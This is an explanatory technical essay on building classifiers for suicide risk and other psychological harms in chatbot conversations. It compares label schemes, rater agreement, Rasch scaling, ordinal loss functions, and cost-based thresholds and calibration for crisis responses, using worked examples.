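Gaur, Alambo and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge-aware Assessment of Severity of Suicide Risk for Early Intervention*, used expert labels to sort 500 Reddit users into five classes. A follow-up, *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021), lists supportive users, ideation, behaviour and attempts. These classes keep the broad order from thought to action, but a single ideation class covers all of the C-SSRS's ranked types of suicidal thought. "Supportive" also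 describes a role rather than a level of risk. A user who comforts strangers on a forum may also be suicidal, but the scheme gives each user only one class.

Zirikly and colleagues describe a contest in which 15 teams tried to predict how raters had judged the suicide risk of Reddit users who had posted on a suicide forum. Raters chose between no, low, moderate and severe risk, where "severe" meant they believed the person was at high risk of attempting suicide in the near future. Their instructions listed four kinds of evidence: thoughts, feelings such as hopelessness, logistics such as access to means, and context such as past attempts. Raters weighed all of this but recorded only the final level. That level is easy to use for deciding whom to help first, but it doesn't show whether a "moderate" came from hopelessness or from a past attempt.

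The winning system scored lowest on the middle levels, with an F1 of 0.74 for no risk, 0.24 for low, 0.40 for moderate and 0.54 for severe. This was partly because examples were scarce. Only 50 of the 496 labelled forum users in the training data were at low risk. But human raters had also found the middle levels harder.

*PsyGUARD* (Qiu, Ma and Lan, 2024) keeps more of the detail in its scheme for Chinese counselling messages. Its 11 classes separate self-injury from suicide and include passive ideation, active ideation, a plan, preparation and an attempt. Other classes cover aggression and general questions about suicide, such as how to help a friend. A message can have several labels, although only 206 of the 14,800 do. The scheme does not record how intense the thoughts are. Such fine classes can also be very small. The whole dataset contains only 22 examples of preparation, far too few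 to teach a model much.

Ma and colleagues took a different approach with 383 calls to Lebanon's suicide helpline, where operators had recorded the five types of thought as present or absent. The team turned them into two yes-or-no questions:

- at risk = a wish to be dead OR general suicidal thoughts
- high risk = a method OR some intent OR a specific plan

A call can be positive on both, either or neither. The scheme requires no assumption about the distances between the types, but it gives a caller who has thought of a method the same "high risk" label as one with a plan and the intention to carry it out. It also omits behaviour. Because one "yes" is enough, a single wrong tick makes the label positive. If operators wrongly ticked each of the three high-risk items in 2% of calls, independently, about 6% of calls where none of the items applied would be labelled high risk.

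Ma's team handled missing answers well. If an operator recorded a wish to be dead but never asked about general thoughts, the team labeled the call at risk, because the missing answer couldn't change the label. If the operator recorded no wish to be dead and never asked the other question, the right label was unknown, so the team left the call out instead of counting it as a "no". Chat logs have far more of these gaps because nobody is working through a list of questions.

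The best models identified high-risk calls better than at-risk ones, scoring 85 versus 79 out of 100 on English translations. The test set had only 18 high-risk calls, so the difference could be luck, but Ma and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People state a plan or an intention fairly directly, whereas a wish to be dead often sounds like ordinary distress.

### Schemes that only name the harm

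Some builders do not rate severity. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) label each message in a mental health chat as safe, self-harm or harm to others. They chose these classes because clinicians have different duties in each case. A threat to an identifiable person can oblige a therapist to protect that person, and suspected child abuse can require a report to the authorities. When a patient has suicidal thoughts, the clinician usually assesses the risk and plans for safety with the patient.

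The classes are mutually exclusive, so a message that threatens both the writer and someone else gets only the more urgent label. The "safe" label also depends on an implicit judgement of severity, because in the training data it includes passive suicidal ideation when the person has strong protective factors, such as supportive relationships. The message about not waking up could therefore be labelled safe or not, depending on what else the user had said.

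*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) gives each message one label, either "no crisis" or one of six crisis categories: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, violence, anxiety, risk-taking, and drug or alcohol problems. Four experts labelled 206 messages and agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.55.

The experts rarely confused one type of crisis with another. Most of their disagreements were about whether a message showed a crisis at all. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it "no crisis" about half the time. For risk-taking, the figure was 36%. Whether a problem is bad enough to count as a crisis is a question of degree, but under this scheme raters have to answer it without a scale.

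### Why ranks don't measure distance

Doing arithmetic with ranked levels can mislead, because the numbers only record an order. Suppose two users are at levels 1 and 4 one week, and both are at level 3 the next. The average rises from 2.5 to 3, so their overall risk seems to have increased. But if a builder had numbered the levels 1, 2, 3 and 10, which keeps the same order, the average would have fallen from 5.5 to 3.

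Item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for tests and questionnaires, offers a way to estimate the distances. It treats each rating as evidence about a position on an underlying scale. In a Rasch model, one of the simplest members of the family, a version that allows for differences between raters looks like this:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − dₖ − s

Pₖ is the probability that a rater chooses level k on a question, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that they choose the level just below. θ is the text's position on the scale, and dₖ is the position at which a typical rater is equally likely to choose level k or the level below. Each question has its own values of d. The last term, s, is the rater's reluctance to give high ratings.

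If a text is at 1.5 and a level has a d of 0.5, the right-hand side is 1 for a typical rater, whose s is 0. That means a 73% chance of choosing the higher of the two levels. The chance falls to 50% for a more reluctant rater with an s of 1, and to 27% for one with an s of 2. In practice, the software estimates θ, d and s from the ratings alone, by finding the values that fit them best. A high rating from someone who rarely gives them therefore raises the estimate of θ more than the same rating from someone who is easily alarmed.

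The result is an interval scale, on which equal distances have equal meanings. A rise of 1 in θ always multiplies the odds of choosing each level over the one below it by about 2.7. This holds only if the model fits the data, and in particular if the questions all reflect one underlying variable.

### Measuring hate speech on one scale

The Measuring Hate Speech project is the most thorough use of this method on text, though it does not address psychological harm. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) set out to build a scale that ran from support for genocide, through neutral comments, to speech defending the groups under attack. They wrote ten questions with ranked answers, covering topics such as disrespect, insult, dehumanisation and calls for violence. More than 10,000 crowdworkers answered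 them for 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

Hate speech makes up 1% or less of online comments, so a random sample would have contained very little of it. The team used a preliminary model to score 54 million comments and then sampled across the range of scores.

Correcting for differences in raters' leniency only works if their assignments overlap. If one rater sees only mild comments and another only vicious ones, researchers can't tell a lenient rater from a mild batch. Four people therefore rated each comment, and every rater's batch included six reference comments spread across the scale, which connected all the raters in a single network.

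The team then trained neural networks to predict the answers to the ten questions from a comment's text, and used the Rasch model to convert the predicted answers into one score. Anyone who doubts a score can check the predicted answers and see, for example, that it comes from insults rather than threats. The conversion worked better when it used the network's probabilities for all possible answers instead of only the most likely one. Kennedy and colleagues report that their models predicted scores on this scale significantly better than Google's Perspective, a widely used tool for scoring toxic comments. The comparison favours their models because they trained them on this scale, while Google built Perspective to measure something slightly different.

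A builder who copied the hate speech project would need a separate scale for each harm. The questions on a single scale must correlate positively with one another. All ten hate speech questions did, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.93, but questions about delusions may not correlate positively with questions about suicidal thoughts. Each scale would need its own graded questions and reference messages at every level. For suicide risk, the questions could cover the wish to die, the intent to act and the person's confidence in staying safe.

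Thousands of crowdworkers would be a poor choice for rating private conversations about suicide. A dozen trained clinicians could replace them if each rated many messages and their sets overlapped. This would also give a better estimate of each clinician's reluctance than was possible for a typical hate speech rater, who saw only about 20 comments. But the correction only removes differences between raters, so if all the clinicians underestimated passive ideation, the scale would too. An interval scale of how much danger a text expresses also wouldn't give the probability of a suicide attempt, which requires data on what happened to people afterwards.

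### When raters disagree

Kennedy and colleagues treat disagreement between raters as noise. They don't need their raters to agree, because the model can correct for a rater who is consistently harsh or lenient. It can't correct for someone who clicks at random, but it can detect answers that follow no sensible pattern, and a builder can then remove that rater.

If raters disagree mostly about one label, its definition may be at fault. When Qiu and colleagues tested the first draft of their scheme, three psychology students reached kappas between 0.51 and 0.57. The team discussed the disputed messages and revised the scheme, and kappa in the next five batches was between 0.74 and 0.82. They also had a rule that any batch below 0.6 went back to the raters until it passed. Such a rule is risky because raters can agree by giving in to one another, without making the labels more accurate.

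Careful raters who understand the definitions still disagree about some messages. These boundary cases matter most when the harm is rare. Three psychologists labelled 1,134 messages for Farinhas and colleagues and were unanimous on 94.4% of them. But 96.3% of the messages were safe, so three raters labelling at random in those proportions would have been unanimous on about 89%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was only 0.57. The psychologists disagreed about roughly 64 messages, more than the roughly 42 that ended up with an unsafe label.

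Using a language model as the rater can hide boundary cases. In Arnaiz-Rodriguez's tests, GPT-4o mini labelled the same messages three times, and its labels matched almost perfectly, with an agreement score of 0.94. The model tended to give the same label each time even to messages that had divided the experts, although those messages were still just as unclear.

Most of these projects settle disagreements by majority vote, which discards the minority's view. A soft label keeps it by recording the share of raters who chose each answer. If two of three raters choose "self-harm" and one chooses "safe", the label is 0.67 "self-harm" and 0.33 "safe", and a model can learn to predict those proportions. With only three raters the proportions are crude, and they measure agreement, not severity. To record both, a builder can ask raters for severity levels and store the share who chose each one.

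### A small scheme with three messages

The following scheme (also invented) has three types of harm, each with three levels of severity. Level 0 means the text shows no sign of the harm, though the user may still be affected by it.

| Type of harm | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | A wish to be dead | Thoughts of killing oneself, with no sign of intent | Intent or a plan |
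| Delusional belief | An unlikely belief, held with some doubt | A firm belief that evidence doesn't change | A firm belief that the user is acting on |
| Reliance on the chatbot | Prefers it to people for some kinds of support | Usually turns to it instead of people | Has cut people off in favour of it |

Raters score each message for every type of harm, so one message can have several. They record suicidal behaviour separately as none, preparation or an attempt, following the C-SSRS. The levels aren't comparable between types, because level 2 for reliance is much less urgent than level 2 for suicidal thoughts.

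Three raters apply the scheme to two messages from earlier and a new one:

- A: "I'm not going to do anything. But most nights I hope I just don't wake up."
- B: "Everything's sorted for Friday. Thank you for being so kind to me."
- C: "My sister says the radio isn't talking about me, so I've stopped answering her calls. You're the only one I talk to now."

| Message | Suicidal thoughts | Suicidal behaviour | Delusional belief | Reliance on the chatbot |
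|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | None, none, none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 3 | None, none, preparation | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | None, none, none | 2, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

The raters of message C disagree about whether ignoring a sister's calls counts as acting on the belief. The builder can settle that by adding an example to the definition of level 3. Rewording the definitions wouldn't settle message B, because the text doesn't show whether the user is going on holiday or planning to die. Messages A and B both average 1 for suicidal thoughts, although nobody gave B a 1. A majority vote would label B as harmless in the training data, while a soft label would assign one-third to the highest level.

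## Training a model on ordered levels

Once the messages are labelled, a builder has to choose a loss function, the formula that scores how wrong a model is on each training example. Training adjusts the model to reduce that score. Labels from 1 (no personal risk) to 4 (an attempt or immediate danger) can be used with several loss functions, which are based on different interpretations of the numbers.

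### What each loss assumes

Softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for sorting things into classes, treats the levels as names. The model gives every level a probability, the probabilities sum to 1, and the loss depends only on the probability of the correct level, y:

loss = −ln p_y

The loss doesn't depend on how the rest of the probability is spread across the other levels. *Comparator Loss* (2025), a paper on grading illness from speech, points out that this kind of loss makes no assumption about the order of the classes. A model may still learn the order from the texts, since posts at neighbouring levels tend to be similar.

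Regression treats the levels as quantities. The model outputs one number, ŷ, and the usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (ŷ − y)²

This treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which nobody has established for suicide risk.

Cumulative models use the order without fixing the distances. They replace one question with K possible answers by K − 1 linked yes-or-no questions. With four levels, the questions are whether the text is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, so a text at level 3 has the answers yes, yes, no. The best-known cumulative model is proportional odds. Tran, Phung and colleagues (2014), in *Stabilized Sparse Ordinal Regression for Medical Risk Stratification*, explain the idea behind it: risk is continuous, and thresholds divide it into consecutive intervals. CORAL ("consistent rank logits") applies the same idea to neural networks:

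P(y > k) = σ(s + b_k)

Here s is a single score that the network calculates from the text, b_k is an offset for each question, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If the offsets are 2, 0 and −2 and a text scores 1, its probabilities of being above levels 1, 2 and 3 are 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27. Starting from 1, subtracting each probability from the one before gives 0.05, 0.22 and 0.46 for the first three levels, and the fourth level has the remaining 0.27.

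The model learns the offsets from the data, so some levels can cover a wider range of scores than others. All the questions share one score, so the answers are consistent as long as the offsets are in order. For example, the model will never rate a text as more likely to be above level 3 than above level 2.

CORAL's drawback is that it assumes evidence counts equally at every threshold. If a mention of stockpiled pills doubles the odds that a text is above level 1, it must also double the odds that the text is above level 3. *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021) relaxes this assumption with CORN, which learns each threshold only from texts above the previous one. On reviews from TripAdvisor and Coursera, CORN had the smallest average error, while CORAL did better on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily.

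Independent sigmoids suit multi-label classification. Each harm h gets its own probability, and the loss adds up the errors:

loss = −Σₕ [tₕ ln pₕ + (1 − tₕ) ln(1 − pₕ)]

Here tₕ is 1 if the harm is present and 0 if it isn't. This loss assumes no order and allows any combination of labels. It is a poor fit for the levels of one scale, because the model could put a text at levels 1 and 4 at once.

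### The same mistake under different losses

Suppose that a text's true level is 4, and two models give these probabilities:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Model A assigns the highest probability to the level just below the correct one, while Model B assigns it to the level for a writer in no danger. Both have a cross-entropy of −ln 0.30, or 1.20, because each gives the correct level a probability of 0.30.

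The expected error, which weights each level's distance from the truth by its probability, is more than twice as large for B as for A. For A it is 3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.60, or 0.85 levels. For B it is 3 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.05, or 1.95 levels.

A cumulative loss picks up this difference. The correct answers to the three questions are all "yes". Model A gives "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, and model B gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Adding up the cross-entropy for each question gives:

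- A: −ln 0.95 − ln 0.90 − ln 0.30 = 0.05 + 0.11 + 1.20 = 1.36
- B: −ln 0.40 − ln 0.35 − ln 0.30 = 0.92 + 1.05 + 1.20 = 3.17

The models do equally badly on the last question, but B also has a large loss on the first two. If each model reported its average level (3.15 for A and 2.05 for B), squared error would also separate them, with losses of 0.72 for A and 3.80 for B.

The classic proportional odds model is cumulative, but its loss would still be 1.20 for both A and B. *Functional effects models* (2025) explains that it trains on the probability of the correct level, as softmax does, while CORAL adds up the loss at every threshold. The proportional odds model's structure does protect against predictions like B. To produce B's probabilities, its thresholds would have to be so close together that no text could get more than about 6% on level 2 or level 3.

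Another option penalises each wrong level in proportion to its distance. *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (2024) gives the formula for this "ordinal log loss":

loss = −Σ |k − y|^α · ln(1 − p_k)

The sum covers every level except the correct one, and α sets how fast the penalty grows. With α = 1, model A's loss is 1.17 and model B's is 2.90.

### Training for order and classes together

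Suicide-risk levels have an order, but they may also call for different responses, so a builder might want a model that learns both the order and the differences between levels. *Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a contest on Reddit data. It uses five consecutive posts by one user, and their times, to predict the level of the sixth. The levels are indicator (no risk to the writer), ideation, behaviour (such as plans or preparation) and attempt.

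The posts go through MentalRoBERTa, a language model pretrained on Reddit posts about mental health, and a second network combines them. Two output layers, or "heads", then make separate predictions from the result. One is a CORAL head and the other an ordinary classifier, and the final prediction averages their probabilities. The training loss is also a mixture:

loss = 0.5 × CORAL + 0.3 × cross-entropy + 0.2 × focal

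Focal loss is a form of cross-entropy that gives more weight to examples the model finds hard.

The original data had 2,480 examples at the indicator level, 3,536 at ideation, 1,019 at behaviour and only 348 at attempt. To get more examples, the team used a language model to write variants of the rare ones. They also collected 3,722 sequences from a suicide forum and chose the labels by a vote among several language models.

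The model's macro F1 (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each level) was 0.35 on the original data and 0.51 on the enlarged data. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.72 levels on the original data and 0.65 on the enlarged data. But the test also changed, because Yang and colleagues evaluated the model on parts of the enlarged data, including labels that language models had supplied.

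The average error is also less impressive than it looks. With the original class counts, a useless program that always answered "ideation" would be off by an average of only about 0.57 levels, because ideation is common and near the middle of the scale.

The team didn't remove either head to see whether it helped. They did remove the network that combines the posts, which lowered macro F1 from 0.519 to 0.502, and the features describing post length and timing, which lowered it to 0.509. They also compared the whole system with two others and credited its lead partly to the two heads. The closer rival had a macro F1 of 0.491 against the system's 0.509, but it had a different architecture and scored higher on weighted F1, which gives common levels more influence. The study therefore shows that a model can train on both losses at once, but doesn't establish that this improves its predictions.

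### Comparisons with ordinary classifiers

Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, trying 31 common techniques on 1,635 Reddit posts by 153 people. They kept each person's posts together when dividing the data, so no model could score well by recognising someone it had trained on. Replacing an ordinary four-level classifier with an ordinal head lowered weighted F1 from 0.758 to 0.736.

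Two runs of the same recipe with different random starting points differed by 0.018, so a fall of 0.022 is only slightly larger than this random variation. The same ordinal head helped on a different architecture. F1 also treats near misses the same as larger errors, so the result doesn't show whether the ordinal model's errors were larger or smaller.

Focal loss, part of Yang's mixture, did no better in this test. The best of six settings beat cross-entropy by 0.013 on the first run but lost by 0.006 and 0.034 when Shelat and colleagues repeated it, so a builder who stopped after one run would have adopted focal loss.

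Ibrahimov, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *AttentionDep*, report a gain with an ordinal loss for grading depression in Reddit posts. Their training target gives most of its probability to the correct level and spreads the rest by distance:

target_k ∝ exp(−β|k − y|)

Their model scored 0.795 on a version of F1 that distinguishes overestimates from underestimates, while the best of 12 other models scored 0.742. However, they never trained their model with ordinary cross-entropy, and the loss they used may have been almost identical to it. They list a "severity scale" of 4.5 among their settings. If this is β, the correct level gets about 98% of the target probability and each neighbour gets about 1%. The gain probably came from other parts of the system, such as its database of facts about mental health.

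A model can also keep its errors small without an ordinal loss. In *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, Li, Li and Gao (2026) used the same posts as Shelat's team. They gave a large language model a written card for each level and asked separately whether a post fit each of the four levels, such as indicator or ideation. The system then chose the level with the highest score. This procedure doesn't use the order of the levels, yet its predictions on held-out users were off by an average of only 0.19 levels. Its weighted F1 was 0.84, so most of its mistakes were probably off by one level.

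None of these studies shows that an ordinal loss reliably beats cross-entropy on mental-health text. An ordinal loss can even increase the error it is meant to reduce. In *Weakly Supervised Fine-Grained Discrimination of Wheat Mold Using Local RGB–HSI Fusion*, a food-science study, switching from cross-entropy to an ordinal objective raised the average error from 0.06 to 0.24 grades. The study suggests this happened because some grades were much harder to separate than others, and because the labels described the stage of mould rather than the severity on each kernel. An ordinal loss could similarly increase error if a builder labelled every message in a conversation with the user's overall risk level.

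### Where order misleads

Models trained on ordered levels can be inaccurate at the ends of the scale, where examples are often scarce. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) used regression to predict scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. The data included scores and a week of chats from 3,953 users of the chatbot Ash. The final system's predictions were off by an average of four points, but they clustered towards the middle of the scale. The system put only one of 29 users with minimal symptoms in the right severity band, and 51 of 127 with severe symptoms.

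Squared error encourages this because the average is the safest guess for an unclear case. Giving rare scores more weight reduced the error averaged across severity bands from 4.67 to 4.31 points, but raised the error across all users from 4.07 to 4.26.

The model ranked users better than it predicted their scores. For every cutoff tested from 3 to 24, a random user at or above the cutoff had at least an 80% chance of getting a higher prediction than a random user below it. A builder could therefore correct some of the bunching by moving the thresholds, without retraining the model.

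The highest level of suicide risk is often rare in the data. Only 114 of the 1,635 posts in Shelat's data described an attempt. The team sent posts that likely described an attempt to a separate language model, which slightly raised the system's overall score, from 0.754 to 0.759. Doing the same for a level the main model already handled well lowered the score.

The standard ordinal losses also treat overestimates and underestimates alike, although missing someone in danger is usually worse than a false alarm. Wu, Li and He (2026), in *EmoTrack*, offer an optional penalty for training on the PHQ-8, a version of the questionnaire without the question on suicidal thoughts. It applies when the true score is at least 10, the usual screening cutoff:

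penalty = λ · max(0, 10 − ŷ)

If the true score is 14, a prediction of 8 adds 2λ to the loss and a prediction of 12 adds nothing. A builder could add a similar term for underestimates of suicide risk, but this would cause more false alarms.

#### Doubt that ends up in the middle

Two messages from the labelling example show a less obvious problem. On a scale of suicidal thoughts from 0 to 3, all three raters scored the message about not waking up as 1. They scored the ambiguous message about everything being sorted for Friday as 0, 0 and 3.

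CORAL's questions are now whether each message is above 0, above 1 and above 2. The share of raters who would say "yes" is 1, 0 and 0 for the first message, and one-third for each question for the second. These targets look very different, but CORAL can adjust only one score per text. For any given offsets, the best score makes the three predicted probabilities add up to the same total as the targets. The targets add up to 1 for both messages, so training pushes the two messages towards the same score.

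With the offsets used earlier, that score puts 46% of the probability on level 1 and 4% on level 3, but no rater chose level 1 for the message about Friday, and a third chose level 3. A softmax model ignores the order of the levels, which is an advantage for messages with two very different readings. If it learned from the raters' votes, it could put two-thirds of the probability on level 0 and one-third on level 3.

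#### Levels that aren't on one line

An ordinal loss also depends on the builder's ranking being correct. Yang and colleagues' guidelines told their labelling models to put any mention of the writer's own past attempt at the top level, whatever the person thinks now. Someone who describes recovering from an attempt ten years ago therefore ranks above someone who has written a suicide note this week. An ordinal loss would penalise the model more for rating the first person as low risk than for making the same mistake about the second. Cross-entropy wouldn't add this distortion, but the labels would still mix history with current danger.

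The solution is to change the labels and record behaviour separately, as the C-SSRS does.

### Several harms in one model

A model can use a different loss for each part of a label scheme. For the small scheme in the labelling example, one network could have a CORAL head for each of the three scales and a softmax head for suicidal behaviour:

loss = CORAL(thoughts) + CORAL(delusion) + CORAL(reliance) + cross-entropy(behaviour)

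The user who had stopped answering a sister's calls got majority labels of 0 for suicidal thoughts, 2 for delusion and 3 for reliance. The targets for the three CORAL heads would be (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the behaviour target would be "none". The model would not need to rank this user's delusion against someone else's suicidal thoughts.

Separate heads could miss useful links between harms, but one result suggests they may miss little. Shelat's team also predicted 24 risk and protective factors, such as hopelessness and having reasons for living. A classifier given the true labels for 23 factors but not the post predicted the remaining one with a macro F1 of only 0.27, compared with 0.70 for the team's full system, which used the posts.

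The wording of the labels mattered far more. With the same model and training data, macro F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.62 when the team replaced 24 unnamed outputs with each factor's written definition and asked the model whether that definition described the post.

### When a prompt is enough

If written definitions help this much, a builder may not need to train a model. A general language model can assign levels using definitions in its prompt. This is the better starting point when there are only a few hundred labelled messages and the definitions state what separates each level from the next.

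Krishnan and colleagues had 516 labelled posts, only 54 of them labelled as passive ideation. Two of their four trained models never predicted that level, and the best prompted models followed the order of severity better than any of the four. None of the trained models used an ordinal loss, so the study doesn't rule out that a model trained with one would do well. But the most accurate prompted model cost about $1 per 1,000 posts, so there is little reason to train an ordinal model on so few examples.

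Prompting is less reliable when the labels depend on conventions that the definitions don't state. In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025), a language model without training examples often failed to follow the order of four depression levels, while trained classifiers learned it. Shelat's team found a similar limit when they asked models to pick out the words that justified a risk level. Their codebook didn't define which words counted, and a model that relied on a general description scored 0.48, compared with 0.78 for a model trained on the annotators' choices.

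A trained ordinal model can also supply one score for several decisions. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (2026) uses CORAL on speech because the same score can separate severe depression from everything else or divide people into several bands. A prompt that returns only a level can't be adjusted this finely. Training becomes worthwhile when the builder has thousands of consistent labels and needs several thresholds. The builder should then train the same model with cross-entropy and with an ordinal loss, several times each, and keep the ordinal version only if it reduces the errors that matter on users who weren't in the training data.

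## Turning scores into responses

The best argument for categories is that a chatbot must make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to show a crisis banner. A builder could write that decision into the labels and train the model on it directly.

A builder can set the threshold in the labels or apply it to the model's scores. Changing a threshold on scores takes minutes, while changing one built into the labels means having people rate the examples again. OpenAI has written that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was tuning the thresholds. Lowering a threshold catches dangerous messages that scored slightly too low, but it doesn't help with one that the classifier ranked below thousands of harmless messages, because those would be flagged too.

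### What an early cut costs

Splitting a bell-shaped score at its top quarter leaves about 73% of its correlation with an outcome, as in the arithmetic on clinical scales. For a cut at any point, the share that remains is:

φ(z) / √[p(1 − p)]

As in the MAMBAC formula, p is the share of people above the cut and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the cut. For a split at the median, the ratio is 0.399/0.5, or about 80%.

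The loss is larger for rare states, which are what harm classifiers look for:

| Share of people above the cut | Correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 1% | 27% |

Most of this loss comes from having only two values. Four equally common levels would keep about 93% of the correlation, which is another reason to think a few ordered levels are enough.

A builder who needs only one decision and is sure where the threshold belongs loses little by training on yes-or-no labels. Those labels become a problem when the right threshold changes or the system needs a second one.

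### A threshold from two costs

The best cut depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p now be the probability that a user is in the state the classifier looks for. C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss:

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) · C_FP

expected cost of not acting = p · C_FN

Acting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which happens when:

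p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Among people at exactly that probability, the system would interrupt 50 unnecessarily for each one who needed interrupting.

The harm attributed to a miss should include only what the response would have prevented, so a less effective response needs stronger evidence. If a crisis banner helps one in ten of the people who need it, a miss that looked 50 times as bad as a false alarm is only five times as bad, and the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%.

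How to weigh the harm of each kind of mistake is a value judgement, and builders should make it before they see which threshold gives the best results. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey et al., 2025) reviewed 167 statistical models that estimate a person's future risk. Researchers had checked only seven of them to see whether acting on the predictions would do more good than treating everyone or no one. They had used those checks to pick the thresholds, instead of starting from the relative harm of each mistake.

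### Several responses, several thresholds

A chatbot can respond in more than one way, and false alarms do more harm with some responses than with others. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. A false alarm might then make the user wait briefly. A false alarm that leads to human review does more harm because a stranger reads a private conversation.

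Calling the emergency services can do serious harm. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report that people who have been through a crisis often describe such interventions as fraught, especially those in minority groups at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in hospital against their will.

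If each response is an addition to the ones before it, each needs its own threshold. The cost ratios in this table are invented:

| Added response | How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A supportive reply that asks about safety | 200 | 0.5% |
| Crisis resources | 50 | 2% |
| Human review | 5 | 17% |

A user with a probability of 3% would get the supportive reply and the crisis resources. A classifier with a single built-in threshold of 2% would offer the supportive reply too late and send far too many people to human review.

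The cost of a miss also depends on severity. A builder could give each response a cost at each level of suicidal thoughts in the labelling example (these costs are invented too, and lower is better):

| Response | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply only | 0 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Supportive reply and crisis resources | 1 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Both, with human review | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

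All three raters put the message about not waking up at level 1, where the losses for the three responses are 2, 0 and 5, so crisis resources are the best choice. The raters split on the message about Friday. If we treat their votes as rough probabilities, it has a two-thirds chance of being level 0 and a one-third chance of being level 3. The expected losses are then 33.3, 20.7 and 4, so human review is best. Both messages have an average level of 1, so a system that kept only the average would give them the same response.

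For the message about Friday, the chatbot could also ask what is happening on Friday. Saltz and Leibowicz describe QPR (question, persuade, refer), which trains members of the public to ask someone directly about suicidal thoughts and plans, then guide that person to help. Asking takes little effort, and the answer may move the probability close to 0 or well past the threshold for review.

### When a score of 0.90 means 1.3%

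All these thresholds are probabilities, so the classifier's scores have to be calibrated. Builders often break calibration when they train on rare harms, because they add positive examples or remove negative ones until half the training set is positive. The scores then reflect that proportion instead of how often the harm actually occurs.

Suppose that the real share is 0.15%. A score of 0.90 from the balanced data means odds of 9 to 1. Correcting for the real share gives:

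9 × (0.0015 / 0.9985) = 0.0135

Odds of 0.0135 are a probability of about 1.3%, which is too low even for the crisis resources, although the score seemed high enough for every response in the table.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that researchers had rebalanced the data for 41 of the 167 models and corrected the probabilities afterwards for only one. They had checked calibration for just 15. When other researchers tested two models of suicide deaths on new data, the predicted risks for the top 0.5% of patients were two to four times the actual rate. An error of that size would matter most for human review, because a predicted 20% might be 5% to 10%, well below the 17% threshold.

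Recalibration can fix the probabilities without retraining the model. The builder takes a sample of real traffic, has people label it, and adjusts the scores to match the frequencies they find. At a rate of 0.15%, a random sample of 10,000 users would include only about 15 positives, so it is better to sample high-scoring users more heavily and correct for the uneven sampling.

Calibration matters less when staff time is the limit. If a team can review 500 conversations a day, it can take the 500 with the highest scores, so only the order has to be right. The scores still need to rank users by urgency, which a confidence score may not do.

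### A million users

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is based on what people wrote and doesn't measure how many later attempted suicide. OpenAI warns that it may change as its methods improve.

A classifier that looks for these users might have a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 90% and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly passes over 99% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would give these results:

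| | Users with these signs | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12% of the flags are right. Raising sensitivity until the classifier caught all 1,500 users would increase that share to just 13%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would help much more, because there would be only about 1,000 false alarms and 57% of the flags would be right.

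Whether 12% precision is good enough depends on the response. For crisis resources, a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed user as 50. If the resources were shown to nobody, the errors would add up to 75,000 (1,500 × 50). If they were shown to everyone flagged, the errors would add up to 17,485 (9,985 for the false alarms and 7,500 for the 150 misses). The classifier is clearly worth using, although seven out of eight people who see the banner don't need it.

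For human review, a miss carries a penalty of only 5. The total penalty would be 7,500 if nobody were reviewed and 10,735 if every flag were reviewed, so flags that justify showing a banner don't justify sending every flagged case to a reviewer.

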